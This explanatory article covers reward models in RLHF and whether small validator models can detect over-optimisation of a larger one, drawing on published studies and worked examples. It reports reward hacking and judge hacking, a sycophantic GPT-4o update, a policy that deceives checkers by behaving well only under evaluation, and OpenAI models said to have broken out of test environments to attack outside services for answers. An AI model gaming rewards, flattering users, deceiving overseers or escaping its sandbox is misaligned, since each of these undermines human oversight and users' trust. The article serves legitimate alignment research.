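# Small reward models as validators of a larger reward model

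## Reward models, over-optimisation and what a validator does

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people will like the answer. Companies that build language models use these numbers to train the models to answer better, because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the model being trained is called the policy. Because the number is only a prediction, a policy trained long enough to raise it can end up writing answers that score very well but that people like less than before. A validator is a second reward model that scores the policy's answers but is not used in training, so developers can check whether this has happened.

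### Learning a score from pairs of answers

A reward model is trained on a large set of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected almost 65,000 by showing hired labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asking which summary was better. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that returns one number, and trained the model to score the labeller's choice above the other summary.

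What connects scores to choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick A. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. If the labeller picked B, the training step slightly adjusts the network's weights to raise B's score relative to A's.

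The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 0.73. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that training therefore fixes the scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This makes a score of 2 meaningless by itself. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, the same reward model gave the preferred answers in one public dataset an average score of 17.06 and those in another an average of −4.23. This difference does not show that the first dataset has better answers.

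Researchers grade a trained reward model by its agreement with people, which is the share of new answer pairs where it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Random guessing would score 50%, and 100% is unrealistic because people also disagree with each other. When the researchers on the summarisation project compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another on only 73% of the pairs.

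### Pushing the score up

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The developer samples n answers to a prompt, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and the reward model scores each one. An update to the policy's weights then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Training repeats this over many prompts.

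Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and the usual measure of how far is the KL divergence. Take an answer that the new policy writes, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm, and average over many such answers:

KL = average of log( p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) )

A KL of zero means the policy hasn't changed. At a KL of 6, the new policy's answers are typically about 400 times as probable under it as under the old policy (e^6 is roughly 403).

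A common shortcut for calculating the KL of best-of-n is the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Many papers treat it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. Its true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many answers the developer draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true KL when every answer is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one, as with most free text that isn't very short.

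In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. However, developers can't use KL to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A change of wording that doesn't affect the reward also still raises the KL.

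### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The summarisation team tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the score stops being meaningful. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval fell away from what the reward model predicted, and in the most heavily optimised policies, higher scores went with worse summaries. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues later measured how the onset of over-optimisation depends on the size of the reward model.

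Over-optimisation happens partly because a reward model learns from answers that some earlier policy wrote, and the new policy's answers look less and less like those as training proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the whole problem in terms of this drift.

Length is the standard example. When labellers compare answers, the longer one is often better because it contains more. A reward model can learn from these comparisons that longer is better, which works well enough until a policy starts writing answers longer than any the labellers saw. The bias is visible even before any optimisation. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by making them shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

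In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how this bias affects a policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) as its reward rose. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the reward gain remained. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. They then trained the policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, against 58% with the real reward model. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour longer answers, so the win rates do not establish how much a human reader would have gained.

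In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the extra length was useful. They trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a rule that let an answer keep a smaller fraction of its reward the longer it was compared with the rest of its group. With the rule, answers were much shorter, but the reward rose just as far and test performance was comparable. Extra length can also do harm, because a longer answer makes more claims and each may be false, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In that study, answers nearly tripled in length during training against a checklist of desired content.

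### A check from outside the training

Statisticians faced a version of this problem, overfitting, long before language models existed. A flexible enough curve will pass through all of twenty data points and predict the twenty-first badly, because it has fitted the noise along with the pattern. To guard against this, statisticians hold some points back as a validation set, which the fitting procedure never uses, and stop fitting when the error on this set starts to rise while the error on the other points is still falling. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample.

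Researchers at Anthropic applied the remedy to reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained policies against a model from one half and used a model from the other half only to score the same answers. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower.

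The analogy is imperfect because a validation set consists of real observations, whereas a validator is another fallible model that may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. The Anthropic team acknowledged this about their own experiment. It also matters whether the developer holds back prompts or a reward model. The developers of *Rufus-Air* tracked the reward on prompts that the policy had not trained on, but they computed it with the same reward model that was driving the training. This can reveal a policy that does well only on familiar prompts, but not one that exploits the reward model's weaknesses, because those weaknesses also affect the scores on new prompts. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team also scored their chatbot with a separate, more general reward model, trained on a mixture of public datasets, to check whether their own measure was drifting away from human preferences,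 and they saw no drift.

### Stopping, vetoing and ranking

Developers can ask a validator for three different services, and a model that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The use of a validator closest to validation in statistics is deciding when to stop training. The developer periodically scores a batch of the policy's answers with the validator and tracks the average, which should start to fall soon after true quality peaks. If people's approval peaks at step 2,000 and the validator's average peaks at step 2,600, the signal to stop comes at least 600 steps late, and the policy gets worse in the meantime. If the average falls too early, the developer may stop while the policy is still improving. A gap between the validator's score and the larger reward model's score isn't a reason to stop, since the validator's score can be lower and still rising. Only the shape of the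 validator's curve matters, so rating every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, and random errors on single answers mostly cancel in the average.

*EvalStop* (2026) treats deciding when to stop across many training runs as a detection problem, using scores on separate tests instead of a validator. In simulation, 98% of its alarms were justified, and it raised a false alarm on 1.5% of healthy runs. Nobody has yet shown that it does as well on real runs.

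Vetoing single answers is harder because errors in individual scores are not averaged out. The developer sets a threshold, discards the answers that score below it, and counts two kinds of error: bad answers that pass and good answers that are discarded. If 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, a validator that misses a fifth of the bad ones and rejects a tenth of the good ones lets 10 bad answers pass and discards 135 answers, 95 of them good. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Because scores carry an arbitrary constant for each prompt, a single threshold for all prompts makes little sense unless the developer first subtracts something like the average score of the original policy's answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues give examples of how a veto can work and how it can fail. In one, a reward model gave a good score to an off-topic reply that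 the others marked down. In the other, all the reward models gave good scores to a wordy reply that was beside the point.

The remaining use of a validator is to rank saved versions of the policy. Developers save copies during training and must choose one at the end. A validator succeeds if it ranks the versions as people would. The simplest measure is how many pairs of versions it orders correctly (five versions make ten pairs), though a developer who will release only one version may care more about how much worse the validator's top-ranked version is than the one people prefer. Comparison by people is the rigorous method, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges, but it is slow and costly. For *Llama 2*, Meta compromised by narrowing the candidates by reward score and using human evaluators for the major versions.

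OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its automatic evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it within days. A validator trained on the same clicks would presumably have ranked the flattering version first, so any appeal to "the order in which people would put them" should specify which people, and after how long.

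### Why a validator can be weaker than a target

Training against a reward model amounts to a search for answers that it scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the search finds both kinds. Gao and colleagues give a simple case in which the score is true quality plus independent random error. If quality and error follow bell curves with equal spread, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better in true quality, and the other 1.5 points are error.

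Now suppose a validator scores those same answers, with errors twice as large as the first model's but unrelated to them. Nobody has searched for answers that the validator overrates, so its errors still average out to about zero and its mean score is about 1.5, which is correct. It may easily be off by 2 points on a single answer, but its average over 400 answers will typically be off by about 0.1. A validator that would make a poor training target can therefore still estimate the average score accurately, because the policy is not optimising against it.

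That conclusion assumes that the validator's errors are unrelated to those of the optimised reward model, and that they do not grow as the policy produces less familiar outputs, as might be expected with a weak model. It also no longer holds if the developer keeps retraining until the policy scores well on the validator, because this gradually optimises the policy against the validator too.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards, which also casts some doubt on how strong a training target has to be. However, in one of the paper's own runs, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one within forty steps. An error of that kind ruins the policy if it is in the training target, but in a validator it would have spoiled only a measurement. A validator can therefore be weaker than the model it checks, though how much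 weaker matters in practice.

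## The view that small validators are enough

The case for very small validators goes back to a February 2023 blog post by Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Zyphra and used to head research at Conjecture, both AI companies. Millidge worried that a powerful enough AI planner would find plans that its reward model badly overrates. One remedy is to make the reward model bigger as the planner gets bigger. Millidge doubted that this could go on for long, because a reward model may have only a fixed set of human judgments to learn from, while a planner can train without limit in the world or in a good simulation. He proposed validators as an alternative needing less compute.

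### The proposal

The developer trains several more reward models on the human judgments used to train the main one. So that each computes a somewhat different function, the developer gives them different random starting weights, network architectures or sizes. Millidge made one remark about size, in brackets: "it is probably very possible to use much smaller and lower capacity reward models". The post includes no experiment or calculation to support this.

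The policy then trains against the main reward model as usual. When it produces a plan (for a chatbot, an answer), the validators score it. If they give it low scores, the developer discards it and either restarts planning or rewinds the policy to an earlier saved version.

Validators will sometimes disagree, so the developer also needs a rule for combining their scores. Millidge suggests a majority vote, a weighted average or the worst score, depending on how cautious the developer is. Suppose five validators score an answer at 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 and −2.5, and anything below zero counts as bad. The answer passes a majority vote by three to two. It narrowly fails on an equally weighted average, which is −0.06, and fails badly on the worst score.

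The choice of rule makes a large difference. Say each of the five validators wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer uses the worst score, the validators let through only 0.03% of the bad answers but throw out 41% of the good ones. With a majority vote, they let through about 6% of the bad answers and throw out about 1% of the good ones. Both results depend on independence, because five validators that always make the same mistakes do no better than one, whichever rule the developer picks.

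### A shared core and different quirks

Millidge argues that validators trained on the same data as the larger model can still catch its errors, because a policy under strong optimisation exploits features peculiar to one reward model, in effect "fitting the noise". Models that learn from the same human judgments should agree on the core of what people like, where the data constrain them most. On very strange inputs they have little data to constrain them, so a network's output depends on accidents such as its initial weights.

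Suppose the main reward model gives high scores to answers with three semicolons in a row. The labellers never saw such answers, so their choices didn't correct the error. There is no particular reason to expect a validator that started from different weights to make the same mistake. When the policy starts producing the semicolons, the main model's score rises sharply but the validators' scores don't.

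On Millidge's argument, a validator needn't be as good as the main model, as long as it has learned the core and has different quirks. Making it much smaller saves money and also makes it different. The argument sets no lower limit on size, but there must be one, because a network that has learned nothing also has different quirks. Gao and colleagues trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters and left them out of their results because they did hardly better than chance.

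Eisenstein and colleagues also started by assuming that different reward models err in different ways. They studied ensembles, in which several reward models jointly supply the training signal.

The weak point of this view is that the validators may learn from the same data as the larger model. Millidge thought that training them on different data "would help marginally", which is right if the errors that matter come from accidents of one network, such as its initial weights, but many of them don't. The bias towards long answers comes from the comparisons used in training, so any validator that learned from the same comparisons could pick it up too. Only measurement can show how often small and large models share such errors.

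### What Millidge expected to go wrong

Millidge named three ways the scheme could fail. One is that every verdict leaks information. If the developer rejects a plan and lets the policy try again, the plan that finally passes has been selected partly by the validators. A yes or no carries at most one bit, but a validator that also suggests improvements reveals far more, and a policy with memory can accumulate that information. Over many rounds this becomes training on the validation set, "just with a bad training algorithm", and the validators gradually stop working as a test.

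A later forum post, *detect goodhart and shut down*, proposes that developers describe a goal in many overlapping ways, give the planner some of the descriptions, and hold back the rest to check the finished plan. If the goal is to get a cup of coffee, for example, they might hold back some of their expectations about what a normal plan and its consequences look like. This proposal runs into the same difficulty, since the post warns that a developer could easily keep rewriting the goal until a plan passes.

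One commenter there thought the check would work better if a failure had consequences for the people who wrote the goal. The comment quotes Richard Feynman's 1986 account of the space shuttle's software, which an independent group tested as a customer would. Engineers treated any error the group found as serious and carefully studied how it had arisen. The group had found only about six. For reward models, the equivalent would be to respond to a validator's alarm by finding out what is wrong with the main model, which weakens the validator much less as a check than asking the policy for another answer.

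Millidge also worried that the validators could be too much like the main model. An exploit that works on one would then work on all of them, and the developer would underestimate the problem. Millidge suggested varying the datasets, architectures and initial weights, although an earlier remark in the post was that different data would help only marginally. Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of people in their experiments, had a related worry that correlation between reward models might make their results misleading for real human feedback.

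The remaining failure is deception, in which a policy might produce good plans while the validators are checking and do something else after release. No amount of scoring during training would reveal this. *detect goodhart and shut down* describes a milder case, in which a planner that has information about the check searches for ways around it. Millidge concluded that developers should use validators alongside other methods.

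Millidge didn't discuss whether validators would also block good solutions that are unexpected. Another objection to *detect goodhart and shut down* was that a brilliant unexpected solution and an exploit of a badly written goal are the same kind of thing, and people only call it an exploit when they dislike the result. A check that blocks one will therefore tend to block the other. The reply was that a check made up only of things people want will not block a good plan. That works for a carefully written list of requirements, but a learned validator doesn't guarantee it, since it may give an excellent answer a low score merely because the labellers never saw anything like it.

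### When the labels are wrong

A reader of Millidge's post questioned the analogy between misjudging human values and overfitting. Held-back human judgments test how well a model predicts what people will say, and a model that fails this test has probably learned little about people. But developers also want the AI to extend human judgments to new situations in ways that people would approve of, and a model can pass the most thorough test of prediction without doing that.

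Gao and colleagues mention a case in which researchers trained a robot hand from human feedback to grasp a ball, and it learned only to look as if it was grasping the ball. The people giving feedback approved. A validator trained on such feedback would approve too, and its score would be a perfectly accurate prediction of what people would say. Adding more validators of any size wouldn't help. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it omits this kind of error, because their gold reward model is correct by definition.

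Millidge's *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) limits the 2023 argument by distinguishing two kinds of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns high reward in a way the developers didn't want. Some hacks are idiosyncratic, like the odd sequences of moves that earlier systems found in Atari games, and Millidge compares these to overfitting. Others are broadly useful strategies that generalise and really do earn the most reward under the rules the developers wrote. Millidge thinks the hacks now appearing in the most advanced models are firmly of the generalising kind, and cites OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services that might hold the answers.

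The 2023 argument covers idiosyncratic hacks, but if the policy has found what the reward actually favours, a second model that learned the same standard should favour it too, even if it started from different weights. The OpenAI case still suggests that validators could help. The reward there came from an automatic test of whether the final answer was right, and a stolen answer passes that test as easily as an honest one. Millidge points out that any language model asked about the break-in would have judged it wrong, but the training didn't use that judgment. A validator could have flagged the break-in because it would have had information that the reward lacked. Millidge's original method doesn't provide such information because it gives every model the same data.

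### A model with three quantities

Simple algebra shows how a validator's quality trades off against its independence. The illustration below uses numbers chosen for convenience, not experimental data.

Let V be the true quality of an answer, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The main reward model gives the answer a score B, and the validator gives it a score S:

B = V + E

S = aV + F

E is the main model's error, with variance s², and F is the validator's error, with variance t². Both errors average zero and are independent of V, and V, E and F are all normally distributed. The validator's fidelity, a, is how much its score rises when true quality rises by 1. The correlation between E and F is c, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together.

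Optimisation picks out answers with a high B, so the thing to calculate is the average of V and of S among answers where B equals some high value b. With bell curves, that average is b times the covariance with B, divided by the variance of B. The variance of B is 1 + s². The covariance of V with B is 1, and the covariance of S with B is a + cst. This gives

average V when B = b: b / (1 + s²)

average S when B = b: b(a + cst) / (1 + s²)

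The formula for V is the one that Gao and colleagues derive for a reward model with independent noise.

For example, if s = 0.5, a = 0.8 and t = 1, the validator is less sensitive to quality than the main model and twice as noisy. Answers with a score of b = 3 have an average true quality of 3/1.25 = 2.4, so the main model overrates them by 0.6 on average. If the main model made no errors, their quality would be 3 and the validator's average score would be 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. With unrelated errors (c = 0), the validator's average is 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, and this shortfall of 0.48 is evidence that the main model overrates these answers.

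That warning is not detectable in a single answer, because the validator's scores for answers with the same B have a standard deviation of about 1.06 and the shortfall is only 0.45 standard deviations. The average over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.11, so the same shortfall is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

The need for a whole batch is a problem for Millidge's proposal, which uses validators to reject individual plans. Among the answers that score 3, true quality has a standard deviation of about 0.45, while one validator's estimate of quality (S divided by a) has an error of 1.25. Averaging ten validators reduces the error to 0.40 if their errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the main model's. If the validators' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging ten reduces the error only to 0.93, and adding more validators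 can't reduce it below 0.88.

Real reward models also misjudge individual answers. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained a reward model for safety and set a threshold below which an answer counted as unsafe. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers the model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers.

Shared errors do more damage than noise. With c = 0.6, the validator's average becomes 3 × (0.8 + 0.3)/1.25 = 2.64. This is higher than the 2.4 that an error-free main model would produce, so the warning disappears and the developer is falsely reassured. Scoring more answers only makes the developer surer of the wrong conclusion. In general, the warning disappears once c reaches as/t, which here is 0.4. Because t is in the denominator, it takes less shared error to remove the warning when the validator is noisier.

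By comparison, a validator as good as the main model, with a = 1 and t = 0.5, gives some warning at any correlation below 1. At c = 0.72, its shortfall is 0.45 standard deviations per answer, the same as for the weak validator with no shared error. So in this example, shrinking the validator helps on a fixed number of answers only if it removes nearly all of a large overlap in errors. A developer can make up for some of the noise by scoring more answers, which takes little compute with a small model, but not for the overlap.

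To recognize that 1.92 is too low, the developer also has to know that a is 0.8, and estimating a takes human judgments. The two models' scores alone aren't enough, because in this model S rises with B along the same straight line for ordinary and extreme answers. The ordinary answers would therefore lead the developer to expect 1.92.

Most importantly, true quality always rises in this model, though more slowly than B. With the values used here, the validator's average always rises too, so a developer can't rely on a fall in that average as a warning. Gao and colleagues noticed that their formula doesn't predict a fall in true quality either. True quality did fall in their experiments, so they concluded that independent, well-behaved noise can't be the whole explanation. They attributed most of the fall to the policy drifting away from the reward model's training data. As the policy drifts,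 a, t and c may change too. Millidge's argument in effect assumes that c drops when answers become strange, and a small validator helps only if a doesn't drop with it.

### Early practice

Validators were already in use before 2023. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a team at OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. For some experiments, they replaced human evaluation with a validator trained on a separate part of the comparisons. It scored the answers that the original reward model had picked by best-of-n sampling, and its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The team expected the scores to become too optimistic at much larger n, and considered them reliable only where nobody had used reinforcement learning against a reward model.

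To avoid the waste of sampling n new answers for every measurement, they sampled one larger batch, sorted it by the original model's score and worked out how often each answer would score highest in a random group of n. In a batch of four with n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top answer scores highest in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none, so the validator's scores for them get weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. One batch is enough to calculate the validator's curve for every n up to the size of the batch.

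The *WebGPT* validator had 175 billion parameters, as many as the largest model in the project. OpenAI had changed the training data but not the model size, while Millidge suggested using smaller models trained on the same data. The validator's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a small one would have worked.

Meta's check for *Llama 2*, published five months after Millidge's post, is hard to interpret for other reasons. The second reward model showed no drift, and three annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale also matched the scores of Meta's own reward models well. But Meta's own models, like the second model, had learned partly from public datasets, so they may have shared some of its errors. Meta was also collecting new comparisons every week and retraining its reward models on the latest answers. The team suspected that these updates helped prevent divergence, so there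 may have been little over-optimisation for the second model to find. Meta didn't report how large that model was, so the result doesn't show whether a small one would be enough.

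## Two rival views: capability first, or independence first

A validator could be useful because it judges answers well enough to identify what is wrong with them, in which case it should be at least as capable as the reward model it checks. It could also be useful because it makes different mistakes from that reward model, in which case its data and pretraining matter more than its size. Much of the evidence comes from studies of judges, which are language models prompted to assess whether an answer is right. These results carry over to validators only in part. In some of the studies a policy trains against the judge, which puts the judge in the place of the optimised reward model, and in most of the others the judge only grades existing answers that nobody has optimised.

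### The argument from capability

Training against a strong reward model removes the bad answers that the model detects, so the bad answers that remain are ones it scores highly. If a smaller model detects only some of the faults that the larger one detects, and no others, it will pass those answers too, and the developer will learn nothing from using it as a check.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of such a survivor. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on school mathematics against a 7-billion-parameter judge, which saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted this, scoring it 0.82 out of 1. Nothing about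 the answer looks odd, so a validator can catch the error only by doing the addition. A model too weak to do that has to guess, and *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that language models tend to approve when uncertain, small ones more than large ones.

A weak validator can also reject real improvements. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had each model grade other models' multiple-choice answers by treating its own answers as correct. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a grader can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

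Suppose a policy in training is tested on 100 questions, ordered from easiest to hardest. The grader gets the easiest 70 right and accepts any answer that matches its own. When the grader and the policy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. A policy that gets the easiest 50 right receives a grade of 68, because the grader also accepts 18 shared mistakes among the hardest 30 questions. When the policy improves to 70, its grade rises to 88. When it improves to 90, its grade falls to 76, because the grader rejects 20 correct answers and accepts 6 of the 10 wrong ones. A developer who used this grader as the validator and stopped training when the average grade fell would stop at 70 and miss the later improvement.

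A reward model doesn't work out its own answer and compare it with the one being scored, so its failure is likely to be less clear-cut. It may stop telling good answers apart. Suppose its score is true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. It will correctly rank two answers that differ in quality by 2 points 92% of the time. If the policy improves until its answers typically differ by only 0.3 points, accuracy drops to 58%. Halving the error would raise accuracy only to 66%, so even a better validator would often misrank such answers.

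Better policies also make subtler mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions. The checkers caught a smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. They also rejected a larger share of correct solutions when the problems were hard.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the capability view most directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that exploitation of a judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and this happened faster with a still weaker judge. Supporters of small validators can accept these findings, because they concern a judge that the policy was optimising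 against.

It is also unclear whether the gap between the models matters, or only the judge's own ability. Wang compared pairs of models chosen to separate these two effects. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a 3-billion judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion policy fooled a 7-billion judge, although the first judge had the larger advantage over its policy. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but twelve combinations of policy and judge were too few to settle it. If it's right, a developer would do better to ask whether the small model is good enough to judge these answers than how much smaller it is than the main reward model.

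### Why the reference judge is usually larger

Studies of over-optimisation usually use the larger model as the reference judge. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the size difference imitates real life, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise cites the size difference as its reason for using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers.

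This fits the capability view, because the researchers trust the larger model to be right where the smaller one is wrong. But the gold model is right by definition, whatever its size. The researchers made it large so that the other models would copy it imperfectly, leaving errors to exploit. The design doesn't test whether a smaller model could also have noticed the decline.

When a larger model serves as an outside check, researchers have not relied on its size alone. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones. They worried that its errors might be correlated with those of the smaller models, so they added a second evaluator that hadn't seen the comparisons. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge with 235 billion parameters that plays no part in training. The judge also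 sees a reference answer, so its success could come from its size, its independence or the extra information.

### Many exploits are crude

The reply to the capability view is that a validator can be useful even if it catches no arithmetic errors. To decide when to stop training, a developer only needs to know that the answers as a whole have gone wrong, and many documented exploits are easy to see. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) lists excessive length among the most common and best documented exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues found that assistants overused stock answer formats. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In early versions of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution. The critiques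 grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, which a word limit fixed.

Checking can also take much less ability than solving. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 can take as many as 24 trial divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a 7-billion-parameter model in some cases, including when strong models had written the solutions. Neither checker helped much in those cases, so the finding is only partly encouraging for small validators.

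However, a small validator may not penalize an exploit that is obvious to a person, because it may have learned the same bias as the larger model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist even in the best reward models. Other exploits are subtle. In one of Wang's runs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and those that didn't averaged 183, so length would not have distinguished them.

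### The argument from independence

The capability argument assumes that a small model detects only faults that the large one also detects, but on the independence view it can detect some that the large one misses. The validator's usefulness depends on how well it judges the answers that the main reward model overrated, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

A small validator with the same pretraining and human comparisons as the main model might miss 20% of bad answers on an ordinary test, while a more independent one, with different pretraining and data, misses 35%. A developer would choose the first. But the policy produces bad answers that the main model overrates, and the first validator may overrate most of the same ones. If it misses 80% of them while the more independent validator still misses 35%, the more independent one catches more than three times as many.

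Measuring independence takes some care, because two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%, so it gives a similarity of 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the models' probabilities.

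In the study, judges favoured models that made the same mistakes as they did. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters rated a 7-billion Qwen model 71% correct and a 70-billion Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%. The link between similarity and ratings remained after adjusting for accuracy, and it was stronger for the smaller judges. This counts against using a small model from the same family as the main model to validate it.

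Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. Making a validator larger and more accurate may therefore make it less independent, which is the best argument for a small one.

Pretraining seems to matter for reward models in particular. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares ten of them and finds that those built on Llama favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion. Size is also an unreliable guide to robustness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, each containing a good answer and a version of it altered to exploit reward models. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of alteration than models with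 3 and 8 billion. These models also differed in training, so the comparison shows only that other factors can outweigh size.

Wang's results are harder to reconcile with a simple preference for judges from a different model family. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were tested against the same small Qwen policy. After allowing for the wrong answers each had accepted from the start, the Qwen judge came to accept 37% of wrong answers, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. The judge from the policy's own family was therefore fooled least. But a validator's relationship to the optimised reward model matters more than its relationship to the policy. A closer test of that relationship gives some support to each view. Wang showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. It accepted those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly more often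 than other wrong answers, but it accepted those that had fooled the larger ones more often.

### Independence without ability

A coin toss is useless as a validator even though its errors are perfectly independent, and a model that barely beats chance is only somewhat better. In the model with three quantities, cutting the validator's fidelity from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the number of answers needed for an equally clear warning from 100 to about 5,600. A small model can score that many answers with little compute, but the warning signal is so weak that a slight bias in the validator would hide it.

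A validator can also do well on an ordinary test set but be near chance on the answers a policy produces during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a reward model on such answers. It agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the answers were ones the original policy might have written, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58% to 62% when the original policy was very unlikely to have written them. The policy was exploiting this reward model, so a validator's accuracy might not fall as far, but the validator would face equally unfamiliar answers.

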